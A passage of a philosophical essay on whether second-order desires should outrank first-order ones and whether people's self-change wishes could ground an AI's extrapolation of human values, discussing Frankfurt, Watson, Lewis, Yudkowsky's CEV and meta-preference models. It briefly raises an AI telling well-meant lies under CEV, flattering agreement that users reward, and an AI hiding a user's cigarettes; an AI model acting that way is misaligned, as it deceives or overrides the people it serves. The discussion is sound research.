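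Paul concludes that you cannot make such a choice in the usual way, by working out how good each life would be for you and picking the better one. Instead, you can ask whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. This accurately describes how some people decide to have children, but it is a weak guide to which changes are good, because a person can be curious about almost anything. Someone might want to discover what it is like to be a heroin addict, or to come out of the desire machine.

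The argument also applies less well to most of the changes in this research. A shy man who would like to be outgoing has probably had a few outgoing evenings, and he can try a few more and stop if he dislikes them. He doesn't have to choose between two whole lives in advance. But gradual change may alter his standards before he notices. If each party makes him value popularity a little more, he may never want to stop.

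Agnes Callard, another philosopher, thinks that people normally acquire values gradually. In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student knows that she can't yet hear what is good about it. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value she will understand properly only later. In the meantime she may need other incentives to keep going, such as a good grade. If the class works, she can look back and recognize the value she had only dimly grasped.

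Callard's account explains why the student's later approval seems worth more than that of a patient leaving the desire machine. The student worked towards her new love of music and learned something on the way, while the patient only had an operation. But a recruit to a cult may also study hard, believe that he doesn't yet see the truth, and thank his teachers ten years later. One could say that he was never aspiring, because there was nothing of value for him to learn. The difference would then depend on whether the goal was worth having, which his approval was supposed to help us find out.

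The student's effort gives her many chances to discover that she was wrong, which the patient does not have. If Brahms still bores her after two terms, she can drop the class. Approval means more when people could have left and some did, but a researcher who questions only those who finished will hear mostly from people who like the music. She would also need to question those who dropped out.

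## Whether a second-order desire should outrank the desire it rejects

Marta wants to stop craving cigarettes while she still craves them, so losing the craving cannot have produced her wish. If she approved of the change only afterward, the change itself might have produced her approval. But the fact that her wish came first does not by itself show that it should count for more than the craving, which is also hers and may be stronger.

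### The argument for authority

The case for siding with the wish has three premises:

1. On reflection, Marta identifies with the desires she wants to have, and not with those she wants to be rid of.
2. The desires she identifies with speak for her, meaning that they represent what she wants as a person.
3. When her desires conflict, the one that speaks for her should prevail.

If all three are true, her wish should outrank the craving. The idea behind them is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers since Plato have divided human nature into an "animal" and a "rational" part. On one view of free will that grew out of this division, people act freely when they follow their considered judgements about what is good for them, even against an animal desire.

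The question of which desire should prevail can mean several things. Marta may be asking what to do tonight, while her doctor may be asking what would be good for her. A friend may be asking whether to return the cigarettes she asked him to hide. He could think she would be better off not smoking and still return them because they are hers.

### Only another desire

In *Free Agency*, the philosopher Gary Watson (1975) challenged the premise that people identify with their second-order desires. He asked why someone could not be what Frankfurt called a wanton about those desires, and not care which of them won. Second-order desires are still only desires, he argued, so adding them to a conflict just increases "the number of contenders".

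Suppose Marta also wants to keep her craving, because her closest friendships at work began on the smokers' balcony. She now has two conflicting second-order desires. If a desire gets its authority from a higher one, she needs a third-order desire to choose between them, then perhaps a fourth-order desire to support the third, and so on without end.

Frankfurt had anticipated this problem in 1971, writing that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires. Her commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question. Watson thought this was arbitrary if it only meant refusing to go any higher. If the commitment was what mattered, the orders of desire no longer explained why one desire should outrank another. Marta could commit herself directly to not smoking, without first forming a desire about a desire.

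Frankfurt gave a fuller reply in later essays. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), he compared the decision to deciding to stop checking a sum. Someone could keep checking for ever, but she has good reason to stop once she is confident that she would keep getting the same answer. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), he added that a person identifies with a desire if she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no urge to change how things stand. Being satisfied is not a further desire, so it does not need another desire to support it.

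This stops the regress, but people can lose the urge to change things because they are exhausted or depressed. The comparison with arithmetic also raises the question of what Marta is checking, since a sum has a right answer. If she is checking whether she would be better off without cigarettes, she is asking about smoking and no longer about her desires.

Economists who judge welfare by second-order preferences face the same regress. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes an answer that the economist David George gave in 2001. He argued that most changes in preference are first-order, and that even when second-order preferences change too, they can still be used to judge welfare as long as they don't change in step with the first-order ones. If Marta took up smoking at sixteen and has wished ever since that she didn't want to, her wish has stayed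 constant and can be used to judge the craving. It couldn't be used that way if it had faded as the craving grew. George's answer explains how second-order preferences can serve as a measure of welfare, but not why they should outrank the desires they reject.

### Wanting a thing and thinking it worthwhile

Watson thought the important difference was between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racket into his opponent's face while seeing no merit in doing so, not even a small merit that other considerations outweigh. Watson took a person's values to be the principles and aims that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, define a good and defensible life.

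According to Watson, people usually start by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires they want to act on. Marta decides that smoking isn't worth it, and her reasons for not smoking are also reasons for wanting not to act on her craving. Her second-order desire is a by-product of her judgement about smoking, and any authority it has comes from that judgement. A second-order desire without such a judgement, like the lawyer's passing wish that he cared less about work, would have no authority.

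Watson's account avoids a regress because Marta can reject some of her values only by relying on other values she holds, so she can't reject them all at once. But this shows only that she must rely on some values, and she may have picked those up from a cult. Watson also admitted that it is something of a fiction that most people have a clear conception of the good life. And desires can temporarily colour people's judgements, so Marta's answer could depend on whether she has just had a cigarette.

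David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989) defines values in terms of second-order desires. For Lewis, valuing something means desiring to desire it. Roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Conditions are ideal when we are as fully acquainted with the thing as imagination allows, which involves picturing vividly and completely what it would be like.

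We can criticise a second-order desire without appealing to a third-order one by asking whether it would persist if the person imagined its object more fully. A man in an office may wish he wanted to be a farmer, having pictured the lambs but not the cold February mornings. He values farming, on Lewis's definition, but he might lose the wish if he pictured those mornings too. The test is hard to apply to things people can't imagine well. If Paul is right that nobody can imagine parenthood well enough beforehand, a childless woman who wishes she wanted children cannot apply it properly.

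The definition also makes values depend on what people are like. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) quotes Lewis's own label for the position, "subjectivism with bells and whistles". Lewis thought the theory came uncomfortably close to implying that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, which he denied.

Someone can accept this account without thinking that what Marta values should always win. Nolan explains that Lewis combined it with a fairly standard theory of rational choice, in which a rational person does whatever has the highest expected value given her beliefs. Value in this sense is a balance of her various goals, so a strong enough craving could presumably outweigh a weak wish to be rid of it.

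Knobe's Sandra cases also cast doubt on the idea that the desires people identify with reflect who they really are, but Watson's and Lewis's accounts do not depend on what onlookers count as a person's true self.

### One ordering

Even if Marta's wish does represent her, it might not follow that it should prevail. In 2011 the philosopher Donald Bruckner argued that second-order preferences neither override first-order ones nor add force to the first-order preferences they favour. He ranks them in the same ordering as everything else a person wants. Having a certain preference is something Marta can want, just as she can want to have a garden. Wanting to have that preference gives her a reason to try to develop it, but no separate reason to act tonight as if she already had it.

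For example, Owen reads detective novels every evening but mildly wishes he preferred poetry. An evening with a detective novel is worth 60 points to him, an evening with poetry is worth 10, and being someone who prefers poetry would be worth 5 points an evening. The table shows what he should read tonight on each view, and what would change if he liked detective novels only slightly more than poetry.

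| | Novel | Poetry | The wish trumps | The wish adds force | One ordering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong taste for novels | 60 | 10 | Poetry | Novel (60 to 15) | Novel (60 to 10) |
| Slight taste for novels | 12 | 10 | Poetry | Poetry (15 to 12) | Novel (12 to 10) |

If second-order preferences always override first-order ones, Owen should read poetry however much it bores him and however weak his wish to prefer it. If they add weight, he should add 5 points to poetry, which changes his decision only when the two options' scores are close. Bruckner would leave out the 5 points in both rows, because reading poetry tonight doesn't make Owen someone who prefers it.

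The points do count when Owen can change his taste. Suppose a course would make him enjoy poetry as much as he now enjoys detective novels. His evenings would then be worth 65 points instead of 60, and he should take the course if it isn't too much trouble. But if the course only spoiled detective novels for him, he would prefer poetry, as he wished, and his evenings would be worth 15 points. In that case his small second-order desire should not outrank his large first-order one.

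Sometimes the second-order desire is the one to get rid of. The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel imagined wanting things such as a Porsche, wanting not to want them, and concluding that the second desire should go because it was spoiling the fun.

Someone who thinks the wish should prevail could object that it is a judgement about the other desire, so the two shouldn't be weighed against each other. Bruckner distinguishes a mere second-order preference from a fully reflective judgement about a first-order preference. Owen has only the second-order preference. If he had concluded that detective novels were a waste of his life, that judgement could have more authority, but he would also have a reason not to read one tonight that didn't depend on any wish about his tastes.

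The argument is less convincing for what Frankfurt called second-order volitions. Besides wanting a weaker craving, Marta wants her desire to abstain to be the one that moves her tonight. She gets this by abstaining, so her wish seems to bear on tonight's choice. But if she has the wish only because smoking will damage her lungs, treating it as an additional reason to abstain would count that damage twice. The wish is a separate reason only if she also cares about being a person who can stick to a decision.

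### Shame, overwork and ruthlessness

Dorota loves dancing, but her parents taught her to be ashamed of it, and she wishes she didn't want to dance. Her dancing harms nobody. The argument for giving second-order desires authority seems to lead to the wrong answer here, because it puts her parents' lessons above something she enjoys.

Watson discussed desires that come from upbringing. Someone may feel averse to divorce, and express this in moral language, yet on reflection see no reason to stay married. A person with a puritan upbringing may feel inhibited and still judge that sexual pleasure is worth pursuing. If Dorota would say when calm that there is nothing wrong with dancing, her shame is not one of her values, and her wish has no special claim to outrank the desire it rejects.

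But Dorota may sincerely believe that dancing is wicked. She would then resemble another of Watson's examples, a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no value in acting on them. That belief is part of his values, however he came by it. Watson was explaining when people act freely, which may not depend on whether their values are any good, but the quality of Dorota's values does matter to someone deciding whether to help her stop wanting to dance.

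Lewis's test is more useful here. If Dorota would no longer want to lose the desire once she could fully imagine a life in which she danced and felt no shame, her present wish is a poor guide. But shame may affect what she can imagine, so that when she pictures the dance hall she sees only her mother's face.

If we rank all of Dorota's desires together, her wish to lose one of them counts for as much as she cares about it, which may be a great deal. But she could get relief by losing either the desire or the shame, and losing the shame would let her keep the dancing. Asking only whether she wants to lose the desire would miss that second option.

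Liu's workaholic, who wishes he wanted to rest, is a better case for letting a second-order desire outrank the desire it rejects. His wish comes from thinking about his life, and few people would tell him to ignore it. Watson could say that the workaholic should rest because he has judged his Sundays to be worth more than another report.

Bruckner's view seems to give the less attractive answer, that the wish is a reason for him to change what he prefers but not a reason to rest this Sunday. In practice, resting and changing the preference are hard to separate. Social media use stayed lower after researchers stopped paying people to cut it, and work may be a similar habit. If so, resting this Sunday is one way for him to come to prefer rest. The answer would be different for a surgeon on call this Sunday whose patients need her. She can take steps to care less about work without starting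 that day.

Viktor, a hypothetical owner of a small firm, has scruples about ruining his competitors. He wishes he didn't, because he thinks ruthless people get rich. His wish is plausible, since most people in Hudson's research who scored high on the dark triad traits wanted to become more Machiavellian. The argument for authority implies that Viktor's scruples should give way, because his second-order desire rejects them.

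One could ask Viktor whether he would still want to be ruthless if he could get just as rich without it. If he says no, he wants ruthlessness only as a tool and doesn't identify with it, so his wish to be ruthless has no more authority than his wish for money. The premise about identification is false for him and for anyone else who wants a desire only for its effects.

If he says yes because he admires ruthless people, the argument faces a more serious problem. He has thought about who he wants to be, and his wish may represent his own point of view, but acting on it would be bad for his competitors. On Lewis's definition, he may value ruthlessness without its being a value, since that depends on what "we" would value under ideal conditions. Whether ruthlessness is a value therefore depends partly on who "we" are, which Lewis listed among the questions that such a theory has to answer. Even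 if a desire represents someone's own point of view, that does not show that other people should help him act on it.

### Second-order desires as data about welfare

Economists have traditionally judged how well off people are by whether they get what they choose. But people's choices can conflict. *Which choices merit deference?* (Ferreira, 2022) gives the example of Norah, who picks an apple over a chocolate bar when she chooses a week ahead, but picks the chocolate when she chooses on the spot.

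Ferreira compares three rules for deciding which snack is better for Norah by her own judgment. One counts only choices that stay the same in all circumstances, so it gives no answer. Another counts only choices people make after deliberating, which favours the apple if she took the chocolate on impulse. Ferreira prefers the third, which counts what he calls confirmed choices, those the person would now want herself to repeat in the same situation. Under this rule, if Norah looks back and says she would want herself to take the chocolate, the chocolate is better for her.

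A researcher could ask a person who has made a choice whether she would now want herself to make it again. Ferreira calls the answer a stated meta-choice. It differs from a prediction, because a smoker may expect to smoke tomorrow but want herself not to. A person may also be happy with a vice. If a student who put off revising to watch television says she would want herself to do the same again, Ferreira would not call her choice a mistake.

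When a choice and a meta-choice conflict, Ferreira gives priority to neither. If Norah smokes every day and says she would like to quit, he takes no position on whether smoking is better for her than quitting. He recommends policies that respect both, such as keeping cigarettes legal and offering free appointments with specialist doctors. Under the same rule, Dorota's shame would prevent her dancing from counting as good for her, but it would not make staying at home count as better.

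Ferreira argues that confirmed choices reflect parts of well-being that choices alone can miss, including being the person one wants to be. He cites research in which American adults made hypothetical trade-offs between more than 100 aspects of well-being. Among the aspects that concern the individual, being a good, moral person who lives by her own values ranked fourth, and being the person one wants to be ranked 22nd. Many people therefore seem to give such wishes real weight, but they also care about many other things.

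Ferreira acknowledges that people may answer dishonestly or be swayed by the wording. He suggests that researchers can treat the answers as a measure of second-order desires, but the question is about what people choose, so it does not distinguish a smoker who wants to lose the craving from one who only wants to resist it.

Ji (2026), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, also starts from choices but asks what they reveal about the chooser. In the opening example, a husband asks his wife why she didn't just tell him to do the dishes, and she replies that he should want to do them. She cares about the clean dishes, and also about what it shows if he washes them when he could have sat down. Ji sets out conditions under which an economist could separate the two concerns. In Ji's 2025 draft they appear as two parts of a sum:

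value of a choice = value of the outcome + (ideal value of the option chosen − ideal value of the reference option)

The value of the outcome is how much the person wants the thing itself. The ideal value is how highly the outcome ranks among the things she thinks she should prefer. The reference option is the option on the menu that she judges her choice against. If there is only one option, the part in brackets is zero because she has given nothing up.

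Suppose a man likes beer but thinks he should prefer coffee. He values beer at 9 and coffee at 5, but ideally he would value beer at 4 and coffee at 10.

| Reference option | If he orders coffee | If he orders beer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee | 5 + (10 − 10) = 5 | 9 + (4 − 10) = 3 |
| Beer | 5 + (10 − 4) = 11 | 9 + (4 − 4) = 9 |

He orders coffee whether he judges himself against coffee or against beer. If he judges himself against coffee, he feels no pride in ordering it but would feel guilty about ordering beer. If he judges himself against beer, he feels proud of ordering coffee, and he prefers a bar that also serves beer to one that serves only coffee (11 against 5).

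His second-order preference doesn't always decide what he orders. If the beer were worth 14 to him instead of 9, he would order it in both cases. But the preference does count towards tonight's order, which Bruckner would not generally allow. They differ because Ji defines second-order preferences in terms of behaviour, so ordering coffee is already part of what the man wants. Owen wants a different taste, and reading a poem doesn't give him that.

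Someone who uses such a model to judge welfare still has to decide how to treat guilt. Ji describes a mother who knows that if she tells her child to clean his room, he will play with his smartphone instead and feel guilty. If she cares most about how he feels today, she should say nothing and clean the room herself. But she may tell him anyway because she thinks a little guilt will help him become more responsible. Even if she knew everything he wants, and everything he wants to want, she would still have to choose between sparing him guilt today and trying to make him more responsible.

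## Whether self-change goals could ground an AI's extrapolation of human values

The mother deciding whether to make her child feel guilty knows him well, and her decision affects few other people. An AI that acted on what everyone would want if they were more like the people they wish to be would make such decisions about everybody. Its designers would have to tell it how to learn who people wish to be, and surveys of the changes people want in themselves are an obvious place to start. They could inform the AI but could not supply the values it should act on, mainly because they ask people which traits they want and seldom what they want those traits for.

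### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, even though he chose box A, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. Extrapolating it means working out what a different version of Fred would choose, in this case a version who knows one more fact.

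Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this idea to the whole of humanity and to much larger changes. Yudkowsky described it in one long sentence that he called poetic, then explained each clause.

| Clause | What the AI should do | Yudkowsky's example or comment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "knew more" | Correct people's factual mistakes | Fred would ask for box B |
| "thought faster" | Allow for more and better thinking | After another week's thought, you would see a simpler way to reach a banana |
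| "were more the people we wished we were" | Allow for the changes people want in themselves | Fred would hate less |
| "had grown up farther together" | Allow for people's influence on one another | People do not make their decisions alone in a padded cell |
| "converges rather than diverges" | Leave options open where the future is unpredictable | Humanity has not made some of its decisions yet |
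| "cohere rather than interfere" | Consider how strong and consistent wishes are, as well as how many people have them | A strong, clear wish of 10% might counter a weak, muddled wish of 60% |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Count only the desires people would want it to count | The AI asks whether Fred wants a desire included |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Rewrite or replace the procedure if people would want that | Humanity might prefer something other than CEV |

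Yudkowsky invented rough measures of how an extrapolation can go wrong. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as with someone who would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. If there is too much spread and muddle, a young AI should leave the matter open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

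Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point. An AI that had worked out humanity's volition would use it to decide what should come next, which might be a constitution, a legislature or a different kind of AI. So the designers would not need to get everything right the first time, but they would have to choose the first definition of volition. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different acceptable definitions might lead to different final definitions.

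### Who Fred wishes to be

The clause about the people we wished we were matters when someone's desires conflict with who he wants to become. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalisation and his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concluded that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

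To reach this conclusion, an AI would have to know that Fred wants to be free of hatred and will keep wanting to be, that hatred is his real motive, and that he would drop the plan if he stopped hating. Yudkowsky imagined the AI learning all this from a readout or model of Fred's mind. A researcher with a questionnaire could find out whether Fred wants to hate less and, by asking again later, whether the wish lasts, but could not learn from his answers what he would do about Steve once he had changed.

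The clause protects Steve only because Fred wishes to be better. Viktor, who wants to lose his scruples about ruining his competitors, would become more dangerous if he were more the person he wished to be. Yudkowsky distinguished what is human, or what we are, from what is "humane", or what we wish we were. He hoped that extrapolation would bring out the better side of human nature, but he was not sure it would. Research on self-change gives this hope some support, since most people seem to want some moral improvement, but they usually give higher priority to becoming calmer or more productive.

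### Preferences about preferences

Recommender systems, which pick a user's next song or video, can change what people like as well as predict it. For this reason Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, called for a new field, preference science, which would cover second-order preferences, or meta-preferences, and "preference-change preferences", which are about how preferences should form. Marta, for example, might be glad to lose her craving through practice but object to losing it through subliminal messages.

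Franklin and colleagues also point out a difficulty with extrapolating people's values. Many philosophers and economists define a person's real interests as what she would prefer with full information, time to think and no pressure, but the choice of those conditions is itself a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences show when they are in love or in the middle of an argument, not when they reflect calmly. An AI that calmed them down before working out what they wanted would already have assumed that their calm preferences were the true ones.

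Stuart Armstrong, one of Franklin's co-authors, has sketched how an AI could use meta-preferences. The AI would start from simple comparisons in a person's own thinking, such as wishing she were rich instead of poor, and combine them into one scale of value for that person at that time. Preferences about the world would add up, and preferences about preferences could change how much each one counts. In a simplified form:

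value of an outcome = (weight of desire 1 × how far it is satisfied) + (weight of desire 2 × how far it is satisfied) + …

Suppose Marta's craving for a cigarette has a weight of 6 and her desire to stay healthy a weight of 5, and that she can satisfy only one of them tonight. An AI that ignored her meta-preferences would help her smoke. An AI that counted her wish to lose the craving would help her abstain if that wish cut the craving's weight to 3, but would still help her smoke if it cut the weight only to 5.5. A survey that records how many people want to change doesn't show how large the cut should be.

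Some meta-preferences also apply to themselves. A wish for simple values is itself simple, so it could keep increasing its own weight. A wish for complex values is also simple, so it could undermine itself. Armstrong would handle such loops by starting with a set method of combining preferences and letting certain meta-preferences modify it in limited ways. As with CEV, someone has to choose the initial method.

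### Asking people which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect values directly. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use in making choices that are not merely instrumental. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend, wanting a place where the two of you can talk intimately reflects a value, while needing one that is open is merely instrumental. The definition would separate the shop assistant who wants to be sociable to sell more from someone who values company for its own sake.

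They tried their method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive questions that someone might ask a chatbot, including one about abortion. A chatbot interviewed the participants about what was important to consider when answering. One value that emerged was helping the person find actions that affirm her autonomy, and another was helping her find people with more life experience. Participants then said which of two values was wiser in that context, and the researchers combined these judgements into what they call a moral graph.

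Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not ranked the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had named these women as experts beforehand.

Judging one value wiser than another is close to what Watson meant by valuing, so this method gets closer to people's values than asking about traits does. But the participants said how a chatbot should advise someone, not who they wished to become. Someone may think the wisest advice is patient without wanting to be more patient. The percentages show that people liked the process, but not that they would hold the same values if they knew more.

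### Aspirations and flourishing

Two papers from 2026 also argue that AI should serve something better than people's immediate preferences, and both distinguish their proposals from CEV. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that AI should reflect what people aspire to. For example, users say they value honesty in an AI, but they rate its answers higher when it agrees with them. Kazeev and Phan would train AI to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt it to local values only within those limits.

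Kazeev and Phan object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", meaning that what humanity would want is the only test of a right answer. An AI following CEV would tell well-meant lies if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of them. Kazeev and Phan would rule out such lies whatever humanity wanted. They also note that carrying out CEV requires accuracy and competence, since the AI has to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

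Surveys of self-change would be a poor basis for these limits, since few people rank honesty high among the changes they want in themselves. They might still object to a dishonest AI, just as someone can insist on an honest accountant without planning to give up her own white lies. Kazeev and Phan call on people to build "the AI we wish we were", but what people want to be is a separate question from what they want an AI to be.

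Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They regard CEV as a forerunner but do not assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. In their view, a user could authorise an AI to help her live up to her higher-order goals, but nobody else should set or enforce those goals for her. For example, Marta could have an assistant that talks her out of buying cigarettes, while her neighbour has one that orders them.

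This approach depends much less on research into self-change, because the AI can ask each user. It helps less with decisions that affect those who cannot authorise anything, such as animals and people not yet born. CEV would base such decisions on what present people would want if they were better, so it depends far more on knowing who they wish to be.

### From surveys to an AI's values

Someone who wanted to use surveys for this part of CEV could argue as follows:

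1. Surveys show whom people wish to be.
2. Those wishes have authority over the desires people have now.
3. The wishes concern people's values, and not only traits that are useful to them.
4. Different people's wishes agree enough to combine.
5. People who had changed as they wished would still endorse the change.

If all of this were true, an AI could treat the surveys as a description of the people we wish we were, and act on what those people would want.

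Surveys show part of who people want to be, but the answers depend on how the question is asked. For example, people rarely mention openness as a trait they want to change unless the survey names it.

Whether people's wishes to change themselves have authority depends on the source of those wishes, such as considered judgement or shame, and a form that records only the wish does not show its source. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference.

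The claim about values has the least support. People mostly choose changes for the benefits they expect, and researchers have not surveyed people about which motives they wish they had. If a woman wants to be more disciplined, for example, we still know little about what she would use that discipline for.

People agree more about which traits they want than about what to do with them. German and English speakers, for example, wanted much the same character strengths. But a missionary and a campaigner against religion may both want more perseverance, and if both got it, they would oppose each other harder. *Convergence and Compromise* argues against expecting broad moral convergence, even if nothing major stands in the way of a very good future. It considers the reply that people with very different worldviews already agree on much that is worth bringing about, but finds it unconvincing.

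There is very little evidence on whether people who had changed would endorse the result. Average ideals stayed fairly steady while people's traits changed a little, which is mildly encouraging. But a powerful AI could extrapolate to far larger changes than an online programme produces, including some that would themselves cause almost anyone who underwent them to approve of them.

The surveys support a more modest use. With no other information about someone, an AI could guess that she would welcome help with worrying less or getting more done, and offer it. That guess is of little use for predicting what she would want for everyone else.

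### Calmer and more disciplined

Nadia, for example, is anxious and disorganised and has wished for years to be calm and disciplined. Suppose she gets both wishes. Before the change, she gave money to flood victims whenever the news upset her. She also gave up pork twice after watching a film about pig farms, but started eating it again within a month each time. How she treats strangers and pigs after the change depends on why she did these things.

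| Why she gave money and avoided pork | Effect of being calmer | Effect of being more disciplined | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She thinks that strangers and pigs matter | Little | She keeps to what she decides | She donates every month and stops eating pork |
| She could not bear the pictures | The pictures trouble her less | She keeps to her savings plan | She stops donating and eats pork without a second thought |

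Nadia probably has both motives, and an AI would need to know how strong each one is. It couldn't learn this from her wishes, because they fit either row. The most common wishes in the surveys, for emotional stability and conscientiousness, have a similar limitation, since they concern how steadily a person would pursue her aims and reveal little about what those aims would be.

The AI would learn more from a wish for more compassion, though this is seldom among people's top priorities. It also wouldn't know who the compassion is for. A man who wants to be more compassionate may be thinking of his wife, not of strangers or animals. The wish may also shift his wider moral outlook, as it seemed to among Hannikainen and colleagues' participants.

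An AI could fill the gap by interviewing Nadia about what she thinks matters, as Klingefjord and colleagues did with their participants. It might learn that she thinks pigs' suffering is important and that she is ashamed of going back to pork. But it would be relying mainly on what she already values. Her wish to be disciplined would only help it predict that she would act on those values.

### Two wishes in a different order

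Even a full list of someone's wishes may not determine who they would become. Jonas, a trainee chef, wishes he were more competitive and also gentler. If he becomes more competitive first, he may start to see gentleness as weakness, but if he becomes gentler first, he may no longer want to outdo the other trainees.

| What the AI does in its model of Jonas | What happens to the other wish | Who he becomes |
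| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes him competitive, then checks again | He no longer wants to be gentler | A competitive chef |
| Makes him gentler, then checks again | He no longer wants to compete | A gentle chef |
| Grants both wishes at once | The AI does not check | A chef who is both, and may dislike the mixture |

Let C mean "make him more competitive if he still wants it" and G mean "make him gentler if he still wants it". Then:

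G(C(Jonas)) ≠ C(G(Jonas))

The order would not matter if fulfilling either wish left the other unchanged. Someone with one wish about each of the Big Five traits could have them fulfilled in 120 different orders. Many of these orders might lead to the same person, but the surveys can't show whether they would, because participants report all their wishes before any of them has come true.

*Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner's short talk about AI that learns what people want, gives the general reason for the problem. When someone changes her preferences, for instance by developing more empathy, this will probably also change her meta-preferences, and therefore which changes she makes next. In the discussion afterwards, Ben Pace said that trying to become more agreeable or more disagreeable can have surprising effects on a person's values. Only some people notice in time and correct their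 course.

Steiner compares the process to water flowing downhill. It may stop in a nearby lake, as when a person becomes a little more consistent but is still recognisably herself. Or it may run all the way to the ocean, where people who began very differently end up alike, with no trace of where they started. The comparison suits change that happens in small steps, but Steiner doubts that real people change so smoothly, since a single decision can take someone a long way.

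Following Yudkowsky's clause about extrapolating as we wish, the AI could ask Jonas which order he prefers, though he may never have thought about it. It could also extrapolate him in every order and act only on what all the resulting versions would want. All three would presumably want a safe kitchen, but they might disagree about whether he should fire a slow assistant, which Yudkowsky would count as spread. This is a sensible way to limit the damage, but the more the versions differ, the less the AI can do for Jonas.

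### What it means that a smoker wants to quit

This section has so far assumed that the AI knows what each person wishes. Steiner shows that even knowing this requires a decision by the designer, because "the smoker wants to quit" can mean at least three things. Each person in the right-hand column is invented and fits only one of these meanings.

| What "wants to quit" could mean | Someone who fits only this meaning |
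| --- | --- |
| The smoker would take a pill that stopped him from smoking | A man who never talks about quitting but would take the pill at once |
| The smoker has feelings and ways of talking that go with wanting to quit | A woman who complains about cigarettes every day but would refuse the pill |
| The smoker would edit a powerful AI's code so that it did not count smoking among his real preferences | A man who enjoys smoking and never complains, but would not want an AI to plan his future around it |

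An AI would treat these people differently depending on what its designer took "wanting to quit" to mean. If it means talking about quitting, the AI might hide the complaining woman's cigarettes, and she would be furious. If it means being willing to take the pill, the AI would leave her alone and offer help to the man who never mentions quitting. If it means editing the code, the AI might let everyone smoke tonight but give smoking no weight in its long-term plans.

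The AI could not look up the right answer, because preferences, in Steiner's view, are patterns that we use to predict people and talk about them, not something written down in the brain. On this view, the three meanings share a pattern but have nothing essential in common. Watching the smoker more closely would not be enough either. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can use a person's behaviour alone to work out both what she prefers and how rational she is, without assumptions about what she ought to want or do. Marta might smoke because she wants to, or she might want not to smoke and keep failing.

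Self-change questionnaires mostly record what people say about themselves. The experiments with imaginary drugs and phone limits come closer to offering the pill. The two kinds of evidence can conflict, as they did about confidence. Nobody seems to have asked people which of their desires they would want an AI to ignore, although that question is closest to what CEV requires.

### People who grow apart

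Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, has discussed another worry on an online forum. If a person's true values depend partly on how she would choose to extrapolate them, two people who differ only slightly now might choose different methods, and their extrapolated values could grow further and further apart.

An exchange between Dai and another contributor seems to be an example. Dai would like a trustworthy superintelligent AI to answer philosophical questions, and would love to play like a concert pianist if it took almost no effort. The other contributor thought that repeatedly asking an AI to do things for them turns people into passive consumers, and that playing well is pointless for someone with nothing to say. They seemed to differ only a little in what they valued about human experience, but the other contributor thought the difference changed the endpoint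 a lot.

The difference need not matter where people can live as they choose. Dai could leave philosophy to an AI while the other contributor kept thinking about it. Yudkowsky similarly suggested that humanity's volition should choose a few background rules rather than manage the details of people's lives. But people who share a world have to share some rules, such as whether anyone may keep pigs for meat.

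For such cases Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. People who had grown apart in most ways could then still veto a disaster together. But later in the same essay he moved these rules out of the core proposal, because requiring compromise from the start might make a poor first version too hard to replace.

The wish to be better could make people more different from one another. A commenter in the online discussion *CEV* predicts this because people think about their ideal selves in an abstract, far-off way, and such thinking varies widely. Yudkowsky's clause about growing up together is meant to make people more alike, but the commenter thinks it only hides the difficulty. The prediction seems too pessimistic for traits, since most people want to be calmer, more organised and more sociable. It is more plausible for values, on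 which the surveys provide little evidence.

Another suggestion in the discussion is that an AI should combine people's wishes before extrapolating them. Suppose two neighbours agree today that their village should keep its dairy herd, but after years of reflection one would want to free the cows and the other would want twice as many. An AI that combined their present wishes would start from their agreement, while one that extrapolated each neighbour's wishes first would have to reconcile opposing ones. But combining first also builds in any mistake behind their agreement, such as a shared false belief about how the cows live.

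### Disagreements that are not misunderstandings

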